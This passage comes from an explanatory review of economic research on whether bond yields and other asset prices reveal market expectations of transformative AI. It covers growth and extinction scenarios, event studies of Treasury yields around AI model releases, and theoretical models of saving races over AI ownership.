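| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All sixteen coefficients are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the results for changes more than those for levels, because looking at changes removes errors that stay constant within a country. The twelve coefficients on changes average 0.53.

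In the simplest model, this coefficient is γ. With γ at 0.53, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, still far outside anything in the data. The estimate may be too low, since noisy forecasts tend to push such coefficients towards zero.

The regressions are reasonable evidence that expected growth and real rates move together, but much weaker evidence of how rates would respond to a boom. To limit the influence of outliers, the analysis drops cases where expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. An acceleration of 28 points is more than fifty times the largest change that remains. Even in the most favourable comparison of changes, expected growth accounts for only a tenth of the movement in real rates.

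The correction for default is also questionable. Chow and colleagues subtract the yearly probability of default from each yield, when they should subtract the yearly loss investors expect. If insuring a bond against default costs 1% a year and its holders would recover 60% of their money, their method subtracts more than two points from a yield that default risk raised by about one. They report that their results keep the same sign and remain significant if they subtract the cost of insurance instead.

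None of this proves that growth expectations cause the changes in rates. In the November 2023 version, Chow and colleagues state that announcements of new patents raise both future growth and real interest rates. That would be causal evidence, but they give no figures and mark the section "In progress". The December 2024 abstract repeats the causal claim.

### Whether people save less when they expect to die

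No comparable data exist for extinction, so Chow and colleagues turn to studies of individual mortality. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people nearby could expect to live longer, and they saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the true figures.

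People who expect shorter lives invest less in their future. Huntington's disease cuts life expectancy to around 60, and people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Among Americans with similar incomes and attitudes to risk, those who are pessimistic about their own survival save less.

Education may be a better indicator than saving of how much extinction risk people expect, because people can leave their savings to their children but not their education.

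One study covers a change that affected a large part of a population, the sharp fall in deaths in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953. Each additional year of life expectancy raised girls' years of schooling by about 3%. Like the other studies, this one shows how people behave when their own prospects change, but none of them measures an interest rate. Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by some individuals does not necessarily raise rates for the whole economy.

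Fear of nuclear war is the closest historical parallel. The economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett studied it using surveys, including one of 431 Americans in 1990, and the Doomsday Clock, a group of scientists' judgment of how near the world is to catastrophe. The November 2023 paper states that people who saw a higher risk saved more, which would count against its argument. This is almost certainly a slip, because Russett and Slemrod called their 1993 article *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, and in a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, Slemrod found lower saving where people were more afraid.

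These correlations are weak evidence, because saving rates changed during the Cold War for many other reasons. Nuclear war also differs from extinction in that many people could survive it in poverty, and anyone who expected to would have a reason to save more. If fear of nuclear war lowered saving despite this, fear of extinction should lower it further.

### Whether anyone would act on the fear

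A common objection is that people who fear extinction don't borrow money to spend now. Someone who believes that humanity will probably die out may still plan for the future in which it survives, because that is the only future where her plans matter. Such habits could also have helped people's ancestors survive, and economists who assume that people coolly calculate probabilities would miss them.

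In theory, a person who sees a 10% chance of extinction in the next twenty years should shift only a little consumption from the future to the present, because they still have a 90% chance of needing a pension. The evidence from Malawi and from Huntington's disease suggests that people do make such shifts when the danger is personal and they believe in it. It is less clear whether they would respond the same way to an argument about AI.

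The financial reward for acting is small as well. Suppose someone takes out a thirty-year mortgage at a real rate of 3% and is certain that the world will end in twenty years. She expects to escape the last ten years of payments, whose present value is only 24% of the loan. If she thinks the chance is 10%, her expected gain is 2.4% of the loan, which moving costs and bank fees could easily absorb.

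Professional traders normally correct prices that other people get wrong, but a trader who expects transformative AI would gain little from doing so here. If she thinks yields are too low, she can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back for less if yields rise. But she will never collect if she is right about extinction, and if she is right about extreme abundance, she will collect when money is worth very little to her.

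She can still profit if other investors come to share her view before anything happens. A rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the price of a thirty-year bond with a single final payment by 26%, so early believers could make a lot of money. But their profit depends on when others change their minds, which may take years or never happen. In the meantime, yields may fall and force them to close the position at a loss. Unlike an ordinary bet on a bond, a bet on extinction has no date by which the facts will settle it. Prices are therefore likely to reflect this danger less accurately than, say, the risk that a government defaults.

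Those who do believe in short timelines may also own too little to affect prices much. If investors have logarithmic utility and can trade freely, prices reflect their beliefs in proportion to their wealth. Suppose that people who own 5% of all wealth think there is a 50% chance of extinction within thirty years, and everyone else thinks there is none. The thirty-year yield would then reflect a 2.5% chance of extinction, which adds 8 basis points. A larger effect would require many millions of ordinary savers, or the managers of very large funds, to change their behaviour.

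Many of the largest holders of long-term bonds don't choose between present and future consumption. Pension funds buy inflation-linked bonds because they have promised inflation-linked pensions, and central banks hold government bonds as reserves. This demand could help explain why anyone would accept −2.4% a year for fifty years. These institutions ultimately hold bonds on behalf of savers, but a worker who starts to fear AI usually can't tell her pension fund to sell its bonds and send her the cash.

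Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary consumers needn't foresee anything, as long as traders in financial markets do. This is a good answer for growth, because a trader can predict that once a boom begins, people will try to borrow against their rising incomes and short-term rates will rise sharply. Long-term yields depend on expected short-term rates, so they will rise as soon as traders make this prediction. But with a sudden extinction, there is no such period of high rates to predict. If consumers don't change their saving beforehand, nothing in this mechanism raises yields.

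The dispute over market efficiency is therefore partly about which danger or benefit markets are supposed to price. Chow and colleagues start from the view that professional investors have strong reasons to use available information. The four-country comparison gives this view some support, since real yields did predict growth. But that record covers only ordinary growth rates, and investors have never had a chance to learn from a mistaken forecast of extinction.

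Even if yields measure investors' beliefs perfectly, low yields are better evidence against explosive growth than against rapid progress in AI. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if machines surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Investors who agreed with them could expect very capable AI within five years without demanding much higher yields. Chow and colleagues exclude this possibility by defining aligned transformative AI as AI that pushes growth above 30%.

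### New goods and different kinds of growth

In the Ramsey rule, high growth raises interest rates because people get less from an extra dollar as they become richer. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". An extra dollar becomes less useful when growth means more of the goods that people already have, but it may not when growth brings new goods that they could not previously buy at any price.

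Chow and colleagues accept the point and cite a model by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep the value of an extra unit of consumption high, however rich people become. Expecting growth would then be no reason to save less. Medicine that slowed ageing could be such a good. Someone who expected to be able to buy thirty extra years of life in 2045 would want to have as much money as possible by then.

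New goods could make the effect hard to see even if they only partly cancel it. Suppose a boom multiplies consumption by ten compared with its normal path. With γ = 1, a bond's payment would lose 90% of its value in the boom, and a 20% chance of the boom would add 0.66 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. If new goods kept the payment at half its usual value, the yield would rise by 0.35 points.

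The same happens if people care mainly about their consumption relative to other people's. In the extreme case that Chow and colleagues describe, a boom that makes everyone richer together leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before, so interest rates don't change. They regard this case as unrealistic, and some of the effect returns if people care at all about consumption itself.

Both objections apply only to growth, because nobody can buy new goods or envy a neighbour after extinction. Fear of extinction should therefore still raise yields if people act on it. An investor who finds these objections convincing should treat low rates as evidence that markets do not expect extinction, but not as evidence about whether they expect a boom.

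Cowen himself expects real rates to rise, but mostly for another reason. In a newspaper column, he predicts a long period of higher rates because an AI boom would require enormous capital spending and because the productivity of capital strongly influences interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, combines this argument with consumption smoothing. In a February 2026 speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch, he predicts that companies will invest more and households will save less because they expect higher wages. He had already modestly raised his own estimate of the long-run rate.

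Investment makes a rise in yields harder to interpret. Heavy corporate borrowing to build data centres could raise yields even if AI never lifted growth above 4% and nobody expected extinction or extreme wealth. Conversely, Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which safe rates fall to near zero even though growth reaches 11%.

### Why share prices are a worse gauge

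Chow and colleagues give several reasons to look for expectations about AI in bond yields rather than in the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers. The most important is that a profitable boom could make an AI company's shares very valuable, but extinction would make them worthless. Share prices might therefore stay the same even if investors saw a high chance of both outcomes, whereas either prospect would raise bond yields.

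An AI boom might not enrich today's shareholders. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits when Chow and colleagues wrote, and a government might seize a company whose technology became powerful enough. The winning company might not be publicly traded, or might not exist yet. Someone in 1900 who foresaw the importance of cars would still have had to guess which carmakers would survive.

Higher interest rates also reduce the value today of future profits. Suppose that dividends grow at the same rate g as consumption for ever. With no extinction risk, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, and the Ramsey rule turns this into

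1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g).

With ρ = 2% and γ = 2, a share is worth 25 years' dividends when growth is 2%, but only 14 when growth is 5%. Faster growth raises future dividends, but interest rates rise by more. With γ = 1 the two effects cancel and the share is worth 50 years' dividends at any growth rate. With γ = 0.5, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% doubles its price, from 100 years' dividends to 200. (The November 2023 paper states this condition the wrong way round, although its numerical example, equivalent to γ = 10, correctly has share prices falling.)

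Economists disagree about whether γ is above or below 1. Papers on the wider economy usually put it above 1, while papers on asset prices usually put it below. A rise in the stock market could therefore mean that investors expect either faster or slower growth. For bonds, γ changes the size of the effect of expected growth but not its direction.

Comparing companies avoids part of this problem, because a change in the general interest rate affects them all. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests looking for high share prices among AI companies and the businesses they depend on, and low share prices among businesses that AI could replace. This pattern would show which companies investors expect to benefit from AI, but it would look much the same if they expected AI to be only a very profitable kind of software.

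Land and raw materials could become extremely valuable if AI replaced human labour but still needed them to build things. Their prices would then depend on how easily AI could use less of them, which is even more uncertain than AI's effect on consumption. Higher interest rates would also lower their prices, and they would be worthless after extinction.

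## How bond yields moved when new AI models were released

The level of bond yields is hard to interpret as evidence about AI without knowing what yields would otherwise be. An event study avoids this problem by measuring how prices change around news with a known date. In theory, news of faster AI progress should raise long-term real yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell around the release of new AI models.

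### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main model, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They picked these four laboratories because these laboratories' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between competing models' answers.

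News about a model often gets out before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change in yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. They repeat the measurement with 30 trading days, about six weeks, on each side.

These windows overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so the average trading day that year falls within more than three of the longer windows. GPT-5 came out two days after Claude Opus 4.1, so a simple average would count almost every movement in yields around those dates twice.

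To separate the effects of releases that fall close together, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as a sum of effects. If a day comes five days after one release and ten days before another, its change is the typical effect of being five days after a release, plus the typical effect of being ten days before one, plus noise. The regression finds the typical effects that best fit all the days together. Adding these up from the start of the window gives the total change around a release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of different releases add up. Andrews and Farboodi accept that this is imperfect, but prefer it to ignoring the overlap.

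### Could it be chance?

Yields also respond to inflation reports, central bank decisions and much else, so they would show some average change around any 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to judge whether the change they found is unusually large.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each calendar year the same. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how much yields change around dates that have nothing to do with AI. The test assumes that release dates are effectively random within each year.

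That assumption fails if one laboratory's release prompts its rivals to hurry their own. The time-shift test avoids the assumption by keeping the real release dates and shifting the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that yields behave the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of later data, so it leaves out the last eight releases.

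In simple averages, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The regression shows a similar pattern, in which yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. The table gives p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields and the test's assumptions held.

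| Test and window | Ten-year Treasury | Ten-year TIPS | All bonds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days each side | below 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.039 |
| Permutation, 30 days each side | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.132 |
| Time shift, 15 days each side | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.080 |
| Time shift, 30 days each side | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.150 |

The last column corrects for the number of bonds tested. Anyone who checks a dozen bonds has a dozen chances to find a large fall, so the corrected test compares the most extreme result among all the real bonds with the most extreme result in each random or shifted trial. (In the last row it is lower than the ten-year figures because other maturities gave stronger results.)

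Only one of the four corrected results is significant at the 5% level. Trying two window lengths also gives two chances to find a significant result. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling each test's smaller p-value accounts for this, giving 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around AI releases in general is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the results for single bonds imply.

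Other market data offer little support. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, mostly moved as they did around random dates. This doesn't contradict the bond result, because share prices can respond to AI news in either direction. But trading in Treasuries was also no heavier than usual, and some extra trading would be natural if investors were revising their view of the whole economy.

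### When forecasters expected AI sooner

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average over all 30 may mix good and bad news about AI progress. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

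The fall in yields is concentrated in the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. These are the p-values after correcting for the number of bonds:

| Test and window | 17 releases: forecast moved closer | 13 releases: forecast moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days each side | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days each side | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time shift, 15 days each side | 0.030 | 1.000 |
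| Time shift, 30 days each side | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Releases that moved the forecast date further also tended to move yields further, at least over the shorter window. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by the size of each change and found a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. Over the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22 and no longer significant.

Yields fell most when AI seemed to be arriving sooner. This is the best evidence that the fall is related to AI, because an unrelated event that lowered yields would not obviously bring AI forecasts forward as well. It also makes the direction of the move harder to explain, because the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

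Yields barely changed around the 13 disappointing releases, though they should have risen if faster progress lowers yields and slower progress raises them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 releases and 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. This explanation is plausible but has little data behind it. The probability had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise after that, so the averages depend almost entirely on the earliest releases.

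The result for the 17 releases holds up fairly well. The fall in long-term yields is still statistically significant after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. It is also larger than the changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, and Treasury auctions. A few unusual dates could have driven the result. For example, GPT-4 and Claude were released on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any one date makes little difference, but when some combinations of two or three dates are left out, yields still fall but not significantly.

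### What changed from the 2025 version

The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), used a smaller sample of 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using simple averages, Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points. They concluded that recent AI models might have made investors more pessimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both.

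The 2026 version drops DeepSeek from the main sample and adds the regression, the time-shift test and the Metaculus split. Its conclusion is now only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and it leaves open whether they expect AI to raise or lower growth.

In a 2025 study, yields moved no further around AI releases than around random dates, regardless of direction. For ten-year Treasuries over the shorter window, the p-value for the average size of the change was 0.34. The authors had expected unusually large movements in either direction as investors learned whether AI was progressing faster or slower than they had thought. Instead, the movements were ordinary in size but tended to be downward. A steady run of mildly good or bad news might produce this pattern, but so would unrelated downward drifts.

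In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi ended their sample in December 2024 to avoid the tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy that followed. The 2026 version includes the following year, and more than half of its releases came after December 2024.

Even the release dates are partly a matter of judgement. The 2025 version dates Google's Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024, while the 2026 version dates it to 30 January 2025. For xAI's Grok 1.5, the two versions differ by seven weeks. The strongest results come from a window of 15 days on either side of a release, which is shorter than both of these gaps.

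### Whether changed odds of extinction could explain the fall

Yields would fall if new models led investors to see a lower chance of extinction, or of an abundance so great that money no longer mattered. To test whether this could fully explain the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi compare an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-protected one (TIPS) that matures on the same day.

Suppose the ordinary bond would cost 60 cents and the TIPS 80 cents if there were no risk of an extreme outcome. A 10% chance of extinction before they pay out lowers the prices to 54 and 72 cents. The ratio between them is 0.75 in both cases, because extinction makes both bonds worthless. If the odds of extinction or extreme abundance were all that had changed, the ratio would have stayed the same.

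Ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities. The change is marginally significant starting at nine years and more significant at longer maturities. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about something else as well, probably by expecting lower inflation in the distant future.

A lower chance of extinction could still explain the entire fall in TIPS yields, if expected inflation happened to fall at the same time and pushed ordinary yields down further. The price ratio shows that changed odds alone can't explain all the movements together, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in real yields they caused.

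### The simple model's answer

Andrews and Farboodi use a version of the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + δ + γg, to estimate how far beliefs must have moved. Here δ is the yearly chance of either extinction or extreme abundance. They apply the rule to the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for periods more than ten years ahead. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around releases, relative to other dates.

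If impatience is constant, the fall must come from δ or γg. A decline of 0.098 points in δ would account for all of it, as would a decline of 0.049 points in expected yearly growth if γ = 2. The 2025 version reported a fall in rates of 0.132 points.

Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields. In this model, uncertainty about the long-run growth rate compounds over time, so it should lower interest rates more for the distant future than for the nearer future. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell by about the same amount at every horizon beyond ten years. If the model is right, uncertainty seems to have played little part in the fall.

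The authors distrust these estimates because they add up to implausibly large changes. Over 30 releases, either expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, most of the usual 2% a year, or δ would have fallen by 2.93 points. Such a fall in δ would require investors in late 2022 to have expected a yearly risk of at least 2.93%, or about a one-in-four chance per decade, unless other news kept raising their estimate of the risk between releases. But the whole ten-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

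The model also unrealistically assumes that everyone can insure against every risk and that AI's effect on growth is unrelated to the date of any extreme outcome. More powerful AI would presumably affect both growth and that date. Andrews and Farboodi discuss alternatives in which yields fall even though expected growth rises, for instance because the gains go to wealthy people who save most of them.

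### Open and closed models

All four laboratories in the main sample keep their best models closed, meaning customers can use them but can't obtain the "weights", the numbers that make a model work. Other companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. Björkegren (2026) repeated the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

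Yields moved in opposite directions. The table shows the change in basis points from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after.

| | 30-year Treasuries | 30-year TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | −13 to −18 | −7 to −10 |
| Open models | +11 to +15 | +7 to +9 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 | 15 to 18 |

The difference between open and closed models is statistically significant for both kinds of bond, and so is the fall in Treasury yields around closed releases. The rise around open releases is less certain and is not statistically significant in some checks. Across all 47 models, the average effect is close to zero.

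This seriously weakens the idea that investors were responding to AI progress itself. Open and closed models use similar technology, and the Metaculus forecast moved similarly around both. If AI progress lowered yields by changing expectations of growth or extinction, open models should have lowered them too, though perhaps by less because they tend to be less advanced. But Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between stronger and weaker models, or between models closer to the frontier and those further behind.

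He suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI and how widely it will spread. Open models may also lead more companies to borrow and invest. He accepts that other events might have coincided with the release dates, but to explain the pattern, they would have to lower yields around closed releases and raise them around open ones.

His results also conflict with the Metaculus split. Across all 47 models, yields did not move differently when forecasters expected general AI sooner, possibly because the effects of open and closed models cancel out. Among closed models alone, yields fell further when the forecast date moved closer, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but the estimate is extremely imprecise.

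In their 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their original 30. Yields still fell around releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward, though the result was less statistically significant. This pattern therefore doesn't depend on leaving out every open model. But their larger sample still has far fewer open models than Björkegren's, and he shows that the choice of companies can determine whether there is any average effect on yields.

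### AI news and the rise in the neutral rate

Christensen and Rudebusch criticize long windows because unrelated news is likely to affect the result. They use three-day windows instead, arguing that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what news means. Their list of 26 AI releases runs to September 2025 and mostly follows Andrews and Farboodi's, but they move Gemini 2.0 back to December 2024 after checking Google's record of changes.

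The ten-year Treasury yield also fell in these three-day windows, by an average of 1.3 basis points a day over the 75 days they cover. That adds up to about one percentage point, or roughly four basis points per release. The result is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. It is useful support for the finding that yields fall around closed releases, because a three-day window leaves far less room for other news to affect yields.

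Christensen and Rudebusch mainly wanted to explain the rise since 2020 in the natural, or neutral, rate of interest. For each of their four estimates of this rate, they add up the changes that occurred near three kinds of news. The table shows these totals in basis points, from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

| Days counted | Range of the four estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
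| All days | +96 to +147 | +116 |
| Around news about government budgets | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around AI releases | −35 to −23 | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −39 to −6 | −23 |

The neutral rate fell around AI releases, so news from those releases can't explain why it rose overall. AI could still have contributed to the rise, because investors may change their expectations gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours or seeing AI in use, and those changes wouldn't show up on release dates. But the rise began well before ChatGPT was released, which is evidence against AI being its main cause.

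The estimates can also be used to check the simple model. If the average release had lowered long-run real rates by 0.098 points, 26 releases would have lowered them by about 2.5 points. Christensen and Rudebusch find that the neutral rate fell by about 0.3 points. This eightfold difference is another reason to doubt that investors changed their view of the distant future so much, although the two figures needn't match, because Christensen and Rudebusch's neutral rate covers the period five to ten years ahead and their windows are much shorter.

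Since 2020, the ten-year Treasury yield has also fallen around Federal Reserve meetings, by about one basis point a day, nearly as much as around AI releases. It rose on the remaining days.

### The limits of thirty overlapping events

Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply that the ten-year Treasury yield typically moves by about six basis points in a day. Random daily movements of this size add up to a typical change of around 35 basis points over 30 trading days and nearly 50 over 60. An effect of ten or fifteen basis points is small by comparison, so the evidence for it has to come from the average across releases rather than from any single one.

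Because the windows overlap, that average is less informative than an average over 30 separate windows would be. The period from late 2022 to the end of 2025 fits only about 13 separate windows of 61 trading days. Three of the releases came within five weeks in late 2023, on 3 November, 21 November and 6 December. If yields fell in those weeks for some other reason, the average would count the same fall three times. The permutation test accounts for such clusters to some extent, because random dates also fall close together, but it can't show whether AI or something else moved yields during a particular cluster.

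The longer windows also cover roughly nine in ten trading days in the period, leaving few ordinary days for comparison. This is a good reason to put more weight on the results from the shorter windows.

A strong pattern in past data may not continue. Christensen and Rudebusch took their method of adding up changes in yields from a study by Hillenbrand, who found that most of the fall in long-term interest rates between 1989 and 2021 happened in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. Hillenbrand had far more evidence than anyone has about AI releases. Yet when Christensen and Rudebusch extended the data to 2025, they found that the pattern had stopped holding around 2020. Yields had since risen overall, even though they kept falling near the meetings.

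The fairest test of the AI result would use releases that came after it was published. When Andrews and Farboodi looked at 2025 separately, yields again fell around the releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward, but the estimate was less precise than for the full sample. Only seven of their 30 releases came after they first published the finding in July 2025, and three of those seven fell within one week in November.

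## Other ways AI can push safe interest rates up or down

US Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models, whereas the Ramsey rule implies that news of faster growth or greater danger should raise them. The rule treats a country as one person who owns everything and shares in all its growth. But people own different assets and do different jobs, so AI may make some richer and others poorer. The safe interest rate then depends on who buys bonds, what else they could buy, and how well off they expect to be.

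Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca show how much this matters. The prospect of transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% in one model, but lowers the safe rate almost to zero in the other. People save heavily in both because AI threatens their wages.

### Racing to own AI

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, starts from the growth scenario of Chow and colleagues and adds a contest over who will control the AI. Before AI arrives, every household earns a wage and owns some capital. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to

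k^λ,

where k is the capital it owns on the day AI arrives. The exponent λ determines how much wealth matters. If λ = 0, every household receives the same amount of AI labour, so being rich brings no advantage. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital receives 10% more AI labour.

A household can save by buying capital or by lending to other households through bonds. Only capital counts towards its share of AI labour, so nobody will hold a bond unless it pays more interest:

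bond rate = return on capital + strategic premium.

The premium is the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, multiplied by the value of the AI labour that an extra unit of capital would bring.

A rough calculation with Maresca's parameters (γ = 1 and impatience of about 1% a year) shows why the premium can be large. Households start with capital worth about ten years' consumption, so 1% more capital costs a tenth of a year's consumption. If AI arrives, that extra capital brings 1% more AI wages forever, which raises consumption by about 1% in every later year. At 1% impatience, all future years together count as much as about a hundred years today, so the gain is worth roughly a full year's consumption today, or ten times what the extra capital cost. Even a 1% chance that AI arrives within a year therefore adds about ten percentage points to the expected return on capital.

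Households respond by saving around 80% of output. This makes consumption scarce, so giving up more of it is painful, and the premium shrinks. The table shows the resulting interest rates under Ajeya Cotra's and Metaculus's forecasts of when AI will arrive. The Metaculus forecast puts more weight on the next few years.

| How much wealth matters | One year, Cotra | Thirty years, Cotra | One year, Metaculus | Thirty years, Metaculus |
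|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| λ = 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| λ = 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| λ = 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without the race, expected growth raises thirty-year rates but barely affects one-year rates. In this case, people save less than usual and run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years.

All households in the model are alike, so they all save the same amount and none gains an advantage over the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less. But he assumes that saving has no effect on when AI arrives. If the extra savings paid for data centres that brought AI sooner, some of them would be useful.

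The results are best read as an illustration. Maresca accepts that an 80% saving rate is extreme, and he assumes every household shares the expectations of people who follow AI closely.

### Saving when bonds are all you can buy

In Maresca's 2026 model (abstract on Marginal Revolution), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but people who live on their wages can't buy shares or other risky assets. They save "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", in Maresca's words, quoted in the Blockworks financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can only put these savings in safe bonds, so bond prices rise and yields fall.

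The Ramsey rule still applies to each person who buys bonds, but g is now the growth she expects in her own consumption. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, someone who shared fully in 11% growth would want an interest rate of 12% to lend. A worker who expects her consumption to fall by 1% a year would lend at 0%.

Shareholders who expect to get rich should want to borrow at a zero interest rate, which would push the rate back up. For the rate to stay at zero, something must deter them, most likely risk. With ρ = 1% and γ = 2, the version of the rule that includes uncertainty implies that someone who expects 11% growth will be content not to borrow at zero only if that growth has a standard deviation of about 34%. In Maresca's model, the equity premium (the extra return that shares offer over safe bonds) rises from 6% to over 20%, which suggests that shareholders do face very large risks.

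The two models disagree about whether safe rates rise or fall because they differ in what worried savers can buy. In one, everyone can buy capital, and only capital secures a share of AI, so bonds must pay more to attract savers. In the other, workers can buy only bonds, so they compete to lend and accept lower rates. Both models include faster growth, so it can't explain the disagreement.

A small change to the 2025 model would also lower its interest rate. If bonds counted towards a household's share of AI labour, they would no longer have to pay a premium over capital, so the bond rate would equal the return on capital. That return falls as saving adds to the capital stock. With Maresca's parameters, doubling the capital stock cuts it from 2.8% to 0.9%. According to Blockworks, he says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

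American households fall between these cases. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that the richest 10% own almost 90% of shares and mutual funds. Most workers therefore have little stake in AI profits, as the 2026 model assumes, although many could buy shares if they were worried enough.

Household saving doesn't fit either model so far. The personal saving rate has generally fallen since AI came to public attention and is close to its historical low. Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano, economists at the Minneapolis Fed, doubt that many households are preparing for a richer or a poorer future because of AI.

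The 2026 model fits bond prices better. Maresca finds a small negative effect on yields at all maturities, similar to the small falls around AI releases. The model could also help explain Björkegren's finding that yields fell around releases of closed AI models and rose around releases of open ones, if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few owners and open models to spread them.

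### When the gains go to people who save

AI can also lower rates by shifting income to rich people, who save a larger share of their income, even if no one fears for their wages. Suppose that owners of capital save 40 cents of an extra dollar and workers save 5 cents. If AI shifts income worth 5% of GDP from workers to owners, total saving rises by 1.75% of GDP, which pushes rates down.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) uses this idea to model an AI boom. Lower interest rates raise the value of future profits, which supports high share prices and more investment. The new capital then sends still more income to people who save. As a result, an economy can settle into either a lasting state with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, or one with a lot of AI capital, a lower interest rate and higher wages.

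To move from the poorer state to the richer one, the economy needs a period of optimism about AI, when high share prices encourage companies to build. Real interest rates rise then because owners have to postpone consumption to pay for the construction. The economy can still reach the richer state if share prices fall after companies have installed enough capital, but it returns to where it started if they fall sooner.

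A bond's yield therefore depends on how much of this path the bond covers. Suppose short-term rates are one percentage point higher during five years of construction and one point lower after that. The five-year yield rises by one point, the ten-year yield stays the same, and the thirty-year yield falls by two thirds of a point.

Andrews and Farboodi list Caballero's saving mechanism as a possible reason yields fell around AI releases, but the pattern across maturities doesn't fit his path for interest rates well. Around releases that brought AI forecasts forward, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell at every maturity from two to twenty years, and most at short maturities. On Caballero's path, short yields should have risen, unless investors thought most of the construction was already done.

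Rich Americans are also spending some of their stock market gains. The S&P 500 rose by 80% between the launch of ChatGPT and late July 2026. In Horwich's article, McKay estimates that people spend about three cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth, which adds between half a percent and one percent of GDP to consumption. This extra spending pushes interest rates up. Caballero's extra saving would come later, as AI capital earns more of the economy's income.

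### Disasters that people survive

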